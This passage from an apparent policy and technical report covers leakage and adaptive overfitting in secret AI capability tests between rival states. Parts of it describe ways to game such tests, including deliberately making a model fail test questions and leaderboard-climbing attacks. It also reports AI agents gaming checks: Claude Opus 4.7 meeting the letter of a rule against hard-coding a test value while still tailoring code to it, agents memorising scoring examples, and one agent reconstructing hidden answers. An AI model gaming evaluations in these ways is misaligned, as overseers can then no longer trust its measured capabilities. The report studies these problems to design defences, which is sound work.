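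Reporting a second metric has the same effect as adding digits. Aggarwal and colleagues give a three-item example in which neither the AUC nor the log-loss identifies the labels alone, but the two together do, with only two digits each. A follow-up paper, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), extended the result to many other common scores and to scores with limited errors. It recommended differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated random noise, as a defence.

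In a test between states, the tested state is in the contestant's position, because its model supplies the predictions. If the 100 questions had yes-or-no answers and the tested state received an unrounded log-loss, it might be able to work out the whole answer key. The number of right answers would reveal at most 6.66 bits about the key, however the model answered. An agreement that names a metric but not the number of digits therefore leaves open how many bits a result can reveal.

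### Outputs that nobody counted

The number m has to include every outcome the recipient can tell apart, and software often sends more than its designers intended. Heusser and Malacaria examined a login routine in a mail-related server that should have had two outcomes, access or no access, but had three because it added the message "wrong password" only if the account existed. An outsider could therefore find out which accounts were real. The extra outcome raised the capacity from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

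They also analysed larger leaks that others had already reported in the Linux operating system. In one, a programmer filled in only some of a record's fields before sending the whole record to the user, so the empty fields carried whatever was already in that part of the system's private memory. Six network protocols had the same flaw. In another leak, a typing mistake made the code clear one field twice and leave its neighbour untouched. A third appeared only on 64-bit machines, which pad a certain record with four unused bytes to make it a convenient length, and no code filled or cleared those bytes.

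A threshold verdict could have the same faults. A record with a one-bit verdict and four bytes of padding can hold 33 bits, about five times as many as an aggregate score. A one-byte error code would add 8 bits to the verdict, for a total of 9. Even without an error code, a test that can crash has a third outcome, "no result".

The time a result arrives is also part of the output. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (Kawamoto and Given-Wilson, 2015) treats a program's running time as something an observer sees along with its answer. If a test may finish at any second within an hour, the time alone has 3,600 possible values, or 11.8 bits. A verdict that the enclave releases as soon as it is ready could therefore leak more than the exact total released at a fixed time.

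Negotiators can deal with most of this by specifying the output completely: its length, the value of every byte, a single message for any kind of failure, and a set release time. They can also have a program check the software. Measuring how much a program leaks is hard, so Heusser and Malacaria instead tested whether it can produce more than N distinguishable outputs, which existing verification tools can often check. Their method confirmed in about eight seconds that the login routine could produce no more than three. It also proved that the official fixes for several of the Linux leaks worked.

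The two states could limit this check to a short public program that stands between the enclave and the outside world. If that program can send only "pass" or "fail" at a fixed time, the data-processing inequality limits the leak to one bit, whatever the code behind it does. This matters for a test like the 2026 pilot, in which some of the developer's code stayed hidden. The limit holds only if the program is the sole way out, so the states would still have to rule out other channels, such as the machine's power use.

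### What one bit can be worth

The main objection to counting bits is that the count does not measure harm. One bit about a weapons-relevant capability may matter more than a long transcript of harmless answers.

The theory addresses this by weighting what an adversary learns by what it would gain, as the Coriaceous Theorem does. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of taking action w when the secret is x. Before the release, the adversary picks the action with the highest expected gain, V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x). After the release, it picks the best action for each output, and its average gain is V_g(X|Y). The g-leakage is log₂(V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)). Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the action is a guess at the secret, with a gain of 1 if the guess is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

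Gain functions can separate threats that min-entropy leakage treats as equal. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) compares Smith's program, which reveals a whole key one time in eight, with one that always reveals all but the last three bits. Both have practically the same min-entropy leakage, 77 bits for an 80-bit key. The second program is worse if the adversary may guess three times, but the first is worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because the adversary can wait until it knows it has the key.

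A tested state cannot list every use its rival might find for a result, but the number of possible outputs limits how useful the result can be, as well as how much information it reveals. Under the Miracle Theorem, as Alvim and colleagues explain, g-leakage never exceeds min-entropy capacity when gains run from 0 to 1, whatever the gain function and prior beliefs. A threshold verdict can therefore at most double any adversary's expected gain, and an aggregate score can multiply it by at most 101.

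Whether a doubling is tolerable depends on the stakes, which the ratio leaves out. Suppose the testing state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival's model can shut down its power grid, and expects the rival to use the model if it can. The attack would cause $100 billion in damage. Strengthening the grid would cost $10 billion and prevent all of it. Without a test, the cheaper choice is to do nothing and accept an expected loss of $5 billion. With a reliable verdict, the testing state strengthens the grid only after a fail, and its expected cost drops to $0.5 billion. The verdict therefore saves the testing state $4.5 billion in expectation, although it reveals only 0.29 bits on average.

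The verdict in this example cuts the expected loss by a factor of ten rather than two. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover losses, since they are negative gains. If the testing state counts what remains of $100 billion instead of what it loses, the expected amount rises from $95 billion to $99.5 billion, a g-leakage of 0.07 bits. The decision and the money are the same either way, so a ratio that changes this much is a poor measure of harm.

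For economic stakes, Alvim and colleagues prefer the difference between the two expected gains, which is $4.5 billion regardless of the zero point. They also show how a ratio can mislead, using a program that reveals one random password from a database of 1,000 users' ten-bit passwords. By the ratio, the program leaks 10 bits whether an adversary wants the whole database or any one user's password. But the first adversary's chance of success rises only from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still practically zero, while the second's rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

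Differences also have faults. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise in an adversary's chance of success from one in a million to 30 percent a much larger gain than a rise from 40 to 70 percent, though the difference is about 30 percentage points in both cases. The worst case, meaning the largest possible difference over all prior beliefs, is also harder to calculate. Even for an adversary that gains only by guessing the exact secret, the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. Finally, a limit on bits cannot limit a difference measured in dollars or lives, because higher stakes increase the difference without adding any outputs.

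A gain function also measures what the recipient gains, while the tested state cares about what it loses, and the two amounts can differ. If the testing state uses a fail to strengthen its grid, the tested state loses an option to attack that it may never have meant to use. But the testing state could instead use the fail to justify a first strike, and the tested state's loss could then be far greater than anything the testing state gains. To choose a realistic gain function, the tested state would have to know its rival's military plans, which the rival will not share.

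The stakes of a verdict also depend on the subject of the test, which is not reflected in the number of possible outputs. A verdict on cyberattack in general and a verdict on the control software of one country's substations can each reveal at most one bit, so the tested state has good reason to negotiate over the subject of the test as well as the format of the result.

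## How leakage adds up over repeated evaluations

Two rival states are unlikely to stop at one test, because both keep training new models. The simplest way to track what repeated tests reveal is to add up the maximum number of bits each released result can carry. Ten threshold verdicts have at most 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences, so together they carry at most 10 bits. For the other formats too, the upper limit is the number of results multiplied by the maximum bits each can carry.

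| Format | One evaluation (bits) | Ten evaluations (bits) | Monthly for five years (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Pass, inconclusive or fail | 1.58 | 15.8 | 95 |
| Aggregate score | 6.66 | 67 | 399 |
| Per-item scores | 100 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Frequent testing can cancel out the advantage of a coarse format. Seven verdicts can carry slightly more information than one aggregate score, and 100 verdicts can carry as much as one list of per-item scores. At one verdict a month, reaching 100 takes eight years and four months.

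The ledger gives an upper limit on the leak, and the true leak can be much lower. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) considers two releases that don't influence each other. Their combined capacity is at most the sum of their individual capacities if both depend on the same secret, and exactly that sum if they depend on separate secrets.

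A ledger that records the expected leakage of each release instead of its capacity will usually show a smaller total, but that total can be too low, as an example from Kawamoto and colleagues shows. Suppose the testing state is 90 percent sure that a model is safe, and a verdict is right 90 percent of the time. After one fail, safe and dangerous are equally likely, so the testing state has no reason to change its guess, and the min-entropy leakage of one verdict is zero. After two fails, the model is dangerous with 90 percent probability. Two verdicts therefore raise the testing state's chance of guessing correctly from 90 to 97.2 percent, which is a leak of 0.11 bits, even though each verdict alone leaks nothing. A ledger of capacities would have recorded 2 bits, which is far too much, but overestimating leakage is safer than underestimating it.

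### Repeating one noisy verdict

A model that chooses its words partly at random may get 14 questions right on one run and 20 on the next, so its pass/fail verdict can change. Suppose the two states run the same model on the same questions k times, with the same cutoff and fresh randomness each time. The order of the verdicts reveals nothing more about the model's ability, because "pass, fail, pass" is exactly as likely as "pass, pass, fail" whatever that ability is. Only the number of passes matters, and it has k + 1 possible values, so the k verdicts together reveal at most log₂(k + 1) bits about its ability. For ten runs that is 3.46 bits instead of 10, and for 100 runs it is 6.66 bits instead of 100.

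This bound comes from research on timing attacks, in which an attacker gradually works out a key by measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt messages. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying Information Flow Using Min-Entropy*, cites a 2003 attack by Boneh and Brumley that recovered a 1,024-bit key in two hours over a local network. Two defences, blinding and bucketing, together make such measurements resemble repeated verdicts. Blinding scrambles each message at random before decryption, so the attacker cannot choose what the computer works on. Bucketing delays every reply to one of a few set times.

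In a doctoral thesis, Doychev gives the ceiling for b possible times and n measurements as (b − 1) log₂(n + 1) bits, and credits it to an earlier paper by Köpf and Dürmuth. With two possible times, this is the formula for repeated verdicts. With three, it limits the leakage from ten identical repeats of a test with an "inconclusive" option to 6.9 bits, less than half of what the ledger records. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (2010), Köpf and Smith proved tighter bounds that directly limit the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try. Their proof, as Smith summarises it, splits the leak into two steps, from the key to a small set of intermediate values and from those values to the measurements. The measurements cannot reveal more about the key than the intermediate values do.

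Even log₂(k + 1) overstates the leakage, because the number of passes depends partly on chance. Mestel's formula for outputs that involve randomness gives a capacity of about 2.2 bits for ten runs and 3.7 bits for 100. A repeat does not always improve the testing state's guess. If safe and dangerous are equally likely and each verdict is right 90 percent of the time, Kawamoto and colleagues find that a second verdict leaves the chance of a correct guess at 90 percent. When the two verdicts agree, they support the guess the state would have made from the first alone, and when they disagree, safe and dangerous are equally likely again. Going with the majority of three verdicts raises the chance to 97.2 percent.

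*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) found that blinding slows the leak of a system's secret, but that the complete secret still comes out eventually. Repeated verdicts also leak information over time, because the share of passes settles towards the model's true pass rate, which shows how close it is to the cutoff. If a model has the same chance of answering each question correctly, it passes about 94 percent of the time when it averages 14 right answers and about 75 percent of the time when it averages 17. After 100 runs, the testing state could easily tell two such models apart, even though the states agreed on a verdict to hide that difference.

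### Changing something between tests

The logarithmic bound holds only when evaluations are run under identical conditions. *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (Terauchi and Antonopoulos) describes a system that replies at one of two times. The user names a position in a secret string of n bits, and the timing of the reply reveals the bit at that position. Each reply reveals at most one bit, but n replies can reveal the whole string, even if the user chooses all n positions in advance. Similarly, ten verdicts on ten different skills can reveal ten bits about a model.

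Mestel proved that in any deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the leak over many rounds grows either with the logarithm of the number of rounds or in proportion to that number. Mestel calls the first case safe and the second dangerous, and an efficient algorithm can determine which case applies. The theorem does not cover systems with built-in randomness, so it cannot classify a noisy AI test directly, but negotiators could use it to check the fixed rules under which tests take place.

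If the testing state can move the cutoff, it can find a total between 0 and 100 with seven verdicts, provided the model answers the same way every time. Each verdict can roughly halve the range. With a true total of 14, the testing state might ask whether the total is below 51 (yes), then below 26 (yes), 13 (no), 19 (yes), 16 (yes), 14 (no) and 15 (yes), which leaves only 14. Six verdicts would not always be enough, because they can distinguish at most 64 of the 101 possible totals.

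Agreeing on the cutoffs beforehand removes most of this danger. Seven fixed cutoffs divide the totals into eight ranges, so the seven verdicts together reveal at most 3 bits. Identifying any possible total exactly would take 100 fixed cutoffs. The two states may still have an honest reason to change a cutoff after seeing a result, such as new evidence suggesting that models are dangerous at lower totals. But each change makes another verdict on the same model reveal more about its total.

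Keeping the cutoff fixed is not enough if the testing state can change the questions. Suppose it removes six questions that are too hard for any current model and adds six that every model can answer. A model that used to score 14 now scores 20 and fails. This has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by six, and the tested state would not notice.

Small changes to the test can also expose individual marks. Suppose the enclave reports a total of 14. If the testing state then adds one question and the total rises to 15, the model must have got that question right. The second total can only be 14 or 15, so it reveals at most 1 bit beyond the first, although the ledger counts it as 6.66 bits. But that bit is a per-item score, which the two states had agreed to withhold. Removing a whole field can similarly expose the score for that field. If the total falls from 14 to 4 without the 20 questions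 on control systems, the model must have got ten of them right.

Comparing verdicts in this way usually reveals little, because a model with 14 right answers will still pass after one question is added. But if a model has exactly 19 right answers, one short of failing, a right answer to the new question changes its verdict to "fail". The testing state then learns both the original total and the mark on the new question.

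### How many totals reveal every mark

Total scores on different groups drawn from the same set of questions can eventually reveal whether the model got each question right. Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem. Some of n coins are counterfeit, and each counterfeit differs in weight from a genuine coin by a known amount. A spring scale gives the weight of any group of coins, which reveals how many in the group are counterfeit. The problem is to identify all the counterfeits in as few weighings as possible. In an AI test, the coins are questions, the counterfeits are the questions the model got right, and each weighing is the total score on a group of questions.

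For large n, it takes about 2n/log₂ n weighings if all the groups are chosen in advance. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012), Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that about 3.17n/log₂ n weighings are enough and that at least about 2n/log₂ n are needed. Lindström, and Cantor and Mills, later showed that the lower figure is enough.

For 100 questions, the formula gives about 30 totals. This is only an estimate, because the formula becomes exact only as the number of questions grows toward infinity. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) states the sizes for which Lindström's construction works, and these show that 39 totals are enough for 100 questions.

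Counting shows that at least 16 totals are needed to be sure of recovering the marks on 100 questions. The marks have 2^100 possible patterns, and each total has at most 101 possible values, so 15 totals have at most 101^15 possible outcomes, slightly fewer than 2^100. Erdős and Rényi described an argument of this kind informally, and *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) calls it the first use of information theory on a combinatorial problem.

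The counting argument sets the minimum number of totals too low because it treats all 101 values as equally likely. If the marks were random, the total for all 100 questions would nearly always lie between 35 and 65, and its entropy would be about 4.4 bits instead of 6.66. Totals for smaller groups would have even less entropy. At least 23 totals are therefore needed if all the groups are chosen in advance. Choosing each group after seeing the previous totals might reduce that number, but *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) called finding the best constant a central open problem.

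The ledger would count 39 totals as about 260 bits, although they cannot reveal more than 100 bits about 100 marks. This overcount matters less than the fact that every one of those releases complied with an agreement to report only aggregate scores. The same leakage can build up unintentionally if the testing state draws a different selection from the same question bank each month and the model stays the same, because the totals overlap. Random variation in the model's answers would slow this, since the marks would vary between evaluations.

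The theorem also implies a risk to the test items. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the tested state can control its model's answer to each one and receives the total. From each total, the state learns how many answers match the hidden key. This is the board game Mastermind with two colours, and solving it takes at most one more total than the coin-weighing problem. Researchers have used versions of Mastermind to model attacks on bank PINs and on genetic databases, where a series of permitted queries can reveal a person's identity.

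Scores with many digits shorten the process further. A single 15-digit log-loss is too short to encode all 100 yes-or-no labels, but three are long enough. Aggarwal and colleagues describe attacks that use several scores to recover every label when machine precision is limited, and find that extra scores also reduce computing time. The ledger should therefore count every digit released.

### A ledger for each secret

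The two states need separate ledgers for the model and the test. The model's ledger records results sent to the testing state, and the test's ledger records results sent to the tested state. If the testing state gets totals and the tested state gets verdicts, ten tests can add as many as 67 bits to the model's ledger and 10 bits to the test's.

Each ledger covers one version of a secret, so changing the secret can reset it. What happens depends on which side makes the change.

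| | Same questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Both ledgers grow slowly, because only random variation is new | The model's ledger can grow by the full capacity; the test's starts again |
| New model | The model's ledger partly resets; the test's can grow by the full capacity | The test's ledger starts again; the model's partly resets |

Each state can thus protect its own secret in a way that may expose the other's. The testing state can write new questions, but these test the same model differently and may reveal more about it. The tested state can submit a changed model, but it may then learn about the questions by comparing the old and new results.

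A new model resets the ledger only partly, because it usually resembles the old one. If a model scored 14 in January and its developers trained it for another two months, a rival would expect a score of 14 or slightly more in March, so the January result still has some value. A series of results also reveals the speed of progress, which no single result does. Totals of 8, 11 and 14 from three yearly tests suggest that the tested state will reach the threshold of 20 in two more years. Submitting a new model cannot reset the ledger for this secret, because the series measures the changes between models.

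Replacing questions protects the test more fully, provided the new ones are not close copies of the old. If the testing state replaces only 20 of its 100 questions, anything earlier evaluations leaked about the other 80 remains useful to the tested state. The tested state may also have learned something about the test's style and subjects, which would still help it with new questions in the same style.

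### Recipients who pool their results

More than one government may want to test the same model. If three allies each receive a verdict from a separate test, each learns at most one bit, but together they may learn three. A limit on what each recipient learns is therefore a poor guide to what an alliance learns.

*Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) proposes two limits for every release, one on what the new recipient learns from its own result and one on what someone would learn from all the results released so far. The second limit matters because results can reveal far more together than the sum of what they reveal separately, and a malicious recipient could design its requests to exploit this.

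The shuffled list of marks is an extreme example. By itself, the list reveals only the total. A record of how the enclave shuffled it is a random ordering that reveals nothing about the model. But if one ally has the list and another has the record, together they can put every mark back in its place. If the two states counted only what each release reveals alone, their ledger would show 6.66 bits when the allies had up to 100. Measuring each release by its number of possible outputs avoids this error, because the record of the shuffle has an enormous number of them.

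Taylor and colleagues also show how to serve several recipients with less risk. If a later recipient asks the same question as the first and has the same individual limit, the best response is to give it the same answer. The later recipient learns as much as the first did, and pooling the two answers reveals nothing new. In tests on real data, their method of taking earlier releases into account reduced the pooled leak while making the results little or no less useful. Three allies could similarly share the verdict from one test instead of commissioning three.

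That method assumes one data holder who knows everything released so far and how likely each possible secret is. A tested state could keep a list of official results, but it would not know what its rivals believed beforehand, and would know even less about what they had learned elsewhere. Public benchmarks, a commercial version of the same model and reports from spies all give evidence of the model's capability, and none of them would be on the list.

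If a spy has narrowed the total down to 19 or 20, for example, an official verdict reveals which it is. An official verdict on biology may also reveal something about cyberattack skill if both grow with a model's general ability, so it is safer to record the verdict in both ledgers.

### What a leakage budget can guarantee

A leakage budget is an agreed ceiling on cumulative leakage. If the ledger counts the full capacity of every release to everyone who might pool results, a budget of B bits guarantees that the official results multiply anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^B. For example, twelve monthly verdicts use 12 bits and can multiply that chance by up to 4,096. For a random 128-bit encryption key, the chance would still be at most 1 in 2^116. A model's weights contain hundreds of billions of bits, of which 12 are a negligible part.

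The same budget gives almost no protection to the model's total score on the test, because seven verdicts with a movable cutoff are enough to find it. A budget protects only secrets that contain much more information than the budget allows to leak, and a capability level contains little information, however valuable it is.

The testing state can enlarge its secret by writing more questions. Doychev compared two ways to protect encryption from timing leaks. A defender can make every operation equally slow, which removes the leak completely, or accept a small leak and use a longer key. In some settings, the second option was faster and equally secure. A large question bank could likewise make a small leak tolerable. The tested state cannot enlarge its secret this way, because it cannot add bits to its model's capability level.

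The leak can still be concentrated in one part of a large bank. If the bank holds 10,000 yes-or-no answers, a budget of 100 bits exposes at most 1 percent of the information in them, but that 1 percent could be every answer in the current test. A budget limits how much information a recipient gets, but not which information, how much harm a given bit causes, or how much a single surprising result reveals.

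An annual budget limits the rate of leakage but not the total. At 12 bits a year, two states would exchange up to 120 bits in a decade. If a secret stays the same, only a lifetime ceiling gives a lasting guarantee. The states would eventually reach that ceiling and have to either stop testing or agree to a larger leak.

A tested state could exploit this by submitting harmless models until the budget is used up, then fielding a dangerous one that nobody has the right to test. Resetting the budget for every new model would prevent this, but the two states would then have to agree on what counts as new. The tested state might call a major upgrade a minor revision of a model whose budget is already used up to avoid a test, and the testing state might call every small update a new model to get more information.

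## How feedback from a hidden test makes later scores unreliable

The ledger measures what each side learns about the other's secrets, but leakage to the tested state can also make later results wrong. Suppose a model gets 34 of the 100 questions right, which is too many to pass. Its developers retrain it and it gets 25, then they retrain it again and it gets 18 and passes. The model may have lost some of its skill at cyberattack, or the developers may have kept whichever changes happened to lower the score on these particular questions. In the second case, the model that passes could be as dangerous as the one that failed.

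Machine-learning researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it does not require cheating. A developer who tries twenty changes in good faith and keeps the ones that seem to work will keep some that worked by luck. A dishonest state can use a cruder method and make its model answer every question wrong. Limiting feedback does not prevent this, because it requires no feedback.

Only feedback that reaches the tested state causes overfitting, because only that state changes the model.

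### From bits to an error margin

Suppose the testing state draws N questions at random from a much larger pool. The model's true rate is the share of the whole pool it would get right, and its measured rate is the share of the N questions it gets right. If the developers chose the model without any information about the N questions, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two rates differ by more than r is at most 2e^(−2Nr²).

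Feedback breaks this condition, because the developers' choices now depend on the questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, deal with this by counting. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, the tested state can have seen at most 2^k different histories. Each history leads it to submit a particular model, so in principle someone could have listed all 2^k models before the testing state drew the questions. The probability that the measured rate is badly wrong for at least one model on the list is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2^k × 2e^(−2Nr²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for r gives

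r = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2N)).

With 1,000 questions and a 5 percent risk, the error margin is 4.3 percentage points before any feedback and 13.8 points after 50 bits. If the threshold is a true rate of 20 percent, the testing state can be confident that a model is within it if the model scores 15.7 percent or less on the first evaluation, or about 6 percent or less after 50 bits of feedback. Keeping the margin at 4.3 points after that feedback would take about 10,400 questions.

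The format that the tested state receives determines how fast k grows. For a test of 1,000 questions, the margins in percentage points are:

| Format sent to the tested state | No earlier results | One earlier result | Ten earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Aggregate score | 4.3 | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Per-item scores, in a fixed order | 4.3 | 59 | No guarantee |

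*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves nearly the same result as Theorem B.3, with (k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β) in the numerator. That equals k ln 2 + ln(2/β), so the two formulas are identical for scores between 0 and 1. The extra factor of two has a different source, because Gallego bounds the error in only one direction but includes every model submitted along the way as well as the last one, which can double the number of models the bound must cover.

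The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the real error may be far smaller. It also covers only questions from the same pool. If the pool is a poor sample of real cyberattacks, a model can have a low true rate on the pool and still be dangerous.

### How close an attacker can get to the limit

Gallego also proves that one-bit answers are enough to produce errors that grow at the same rate as the upper limit. The proof describes an attack that raises a score, but the same method can lower one. Suppose the pool contains 100 equally common types of question and the model can tell them apart. By chance, the 1,000 questions drawn for the test will include more of some types than others. The tested state sorts the types into 50 pairs and, for each pair, submits a model that does well on one type and badly on the other. It learns whether that model scores above a reference model, and therefore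 which type is more common in the test.

The final model does worse on the more common type in each pair and better by the same amount on the rarer one, so its true rate stays the same but its measured rate falls. For a model with a true rate of 50 percent, 50 such answers would lower the measured rate by about 9 points on average, while the formula allows 13.8. A pass-or-fail verdict provides this kind of comparison only if the reference model scores right at the cutoff, so most verdicts would help the attacker less.

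An older attack uses ordinary scores. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, has a public leaderboard that shows contestants' scores on some of the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a contestant could climb such a leaderboard without building a model. The contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote of them on each label. Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 labels. The score rose from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions, although the final answers would have done no better than chance on new questions.

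### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again, so a contestant whose random guesses do slightly better than chance usually learns nothing.

The proof uses the same union bound, but there are far fewer histories to count because the timing of the improvements and the new scores determine everything the contestant saw. With k submissions and n labels, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), so thousands of extra submissions make little difference.

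Blum and Hardt tried their attack against a version of the Ladder with 4,000 hidden labels, and the error was no larger than chance alone would produce. They also ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through it. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so using the Ladder would have done little harm to honest contestants.

A threshold verdict can work in a similar way if the tested state submits models until one passes and then stops. Every result before the last must be a fail, so only one history is possible before each attempt. Fifty attempts then involve at most 50 possible models instead of 2^50. With 1,000 questions, the margin after 50 fails is 6.2 points rather than 13.8. This advantage disappears if the enclave gives a reason for each fail, because different reasons produce different histories.

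The Ladder gets weaker if one contestant holds several accounts. Zheng's upper limit on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets all the information that an ordinary leaderboard would give. A tested state could do the same by submitting models under the names of several companies or ministries, so the agreement would have to treat all submissions from one country as coming from one contestant.

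Honest developers can still improve their models when feedback is coarse. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents build models on eight datasets, for tasks such as image classification and language modelling. Some agents received a full score for each attempt, and others learned only whether it beat the best so far. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as the others or better. But they had plenty of training data for each task, whereas a state told only that its model failed a secret test would have to write its own practice questions.

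### Scores for each field

Domain sub-scores give the tested state more ways to find lucky improvements, because a model that does worse overall may still set a record in one domain. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) measured this effect with an attack on four collections of language-model tests, each covering several tasks.

In Allouah and Duchi's experiments, the attacker combined two existing language models with different strengths. Each combination used its own random rule to decide which model answered each question. The attacker submitted 2,048 combinations on one collection and 32,768 on each of the others, then merged the promising ones by majority vote. Under one form of feedback, the attacker saw a combination's overall score only if it set a new record. Under the other, the attacker saw a combination's score on every task unless an earlier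 combination had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials and checked the results on questions not used for the feedback.

| Average over the four collections | Scores by task | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between published and held-out scores | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Trials with a false winner | 95% | 49% |

The gap is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. A false winner is a final combination that beats every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final combination came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

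The rates behind these averages vary widely between test collections. On HELM Lite, false winners appeared in under 1 percent of trials with a single score and 99 percent with scores by task. On LiveBench, the figures were 76 and 88 percent, so a single score is not always much safer. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a larger improvement before releasing each result cut the rate from 93 to 67 percent with scores by task, and from 56 to 8 percent with a single score. This requirement can also keep real progress from being reported.

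Sealed hardware would not prevent this kind of attack, because the random rules did not depend on knowing the hidden questions, and a tested state could build similar rules into its model. Limiting how often a state can submit is a better protection. At one test a month, 2,048 submissions would take about 170 years. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development encounters this problem.

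### Overfitting without an attacker

Gallego looked for overfitting where nobody intended to cheat. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each tried to speed up small programs that run on a graphics chip. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography. After each attempt, the model received the program's speed and any errors in a few test settings, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored better. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program in a setting that the search had not used.

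In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the original in the test settings. In 16 of these (30 percent), the gain did not carry over to the new setting. Gallego traced nine of the failures to code tuned to the particular test settings. In two more, the program gave wrong answers in the new setting, and in another three, its general approach suited only the test data. The last two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement in the new setting.

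In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one parameter was always 2 in the tests and wrote a fast routine for that value. The new program ran eight times faster than the original in the test settings, but 10 percent slower when the parameter was 3. The instructions had forbidden building test values into the program as constants. Claude complied by having the program read the value while running and choose the fast routine if it was 2. A treaty clause against "training to the test" could fail in the same way, because a developer can comply with the wording and still tailor a model to the test.

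The experiment used one type of chip and ran each AI model once on each task, so the 30 percent figure is uncertain. The feedback also gave much more information than a verdict would. Gallego estimates that ten rounds with three test settings could carry 1,920 bits, and that the resulting error margin is about 15 times the range of possible scores.

Detailed feedback can also expose the hidden answers. In one task from *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for AI agents, agents predict the flow of fluid behind a cylinder. One agent received its error on each hidden case, treated the errors as equations, and worked out the answers over more than 400 submissions. For tasks with such problems, the organisers combined or reduced the feedback and limited the number of submissions.

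### The evidence from ordinary contests

Overfitting seems to be rare among people who enter contests in the usual way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, used for leaderboard scores during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If contestants had overfitted, their public scores would have been better than their private ones.

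In most of the 34 contests scored by the share of correct answers, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and the private score was about as likely to be higher as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps, but one of them had not been divided at random and the other four had very small test sets, or data from very few people. The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting, though the effect was usually under 1 point. Some contests had up to 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

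ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning, had a much smaller test. Its organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them, and calls this a significant risk of overfitting. If each score has 101 possible values, the formula's error margin for 100 tasks passes 100 points after 43 scores, so counting bits could no longer guarantee that later results were accurate, though they may have been.

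The next version used one set of 120 tasks for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final ranking. Competitors could not use feedback from the first set to tune their systems to the second, but other forms of overfitting were still possible. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. They took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on many similar puzzles. A tested state could likewise write thousands of questions to match a published test design and train its model to fail them, without any feedback from the hidden test.

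### Why states may behave differently

Kaggle contestants have little reason to overfit, because the private part of the test decides who wins. A state has more reason to overfit if reused questions decide whether it passes. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that this difference matters, at least for AI agents. One of the two agents in the experiment memorised the examples that determined its score, but stopped once it was told in a paragraph of its instructions that there was also a held-out set.

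Bertran and colleagues likewise produced overfitting by giving agents access to the test data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the agents set a new record, the score was more than 10 percent better than on held-out data. A tested state could not see the test data as these agents could, but the result shows that agents that do not overfit under ordinary conditions can start to do so when their incentives and access change.

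A contestant also wants the skill that the test measures. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that real progress was easier in these contests than substantial overfitting. A state that has to reduce a dangerous skill may instead find it easier to lower the score on a narrow set of questions. Removing the skill could damage related abilities, such as finding flaws in the state's own software, and the state may want to keep the skill for military use.

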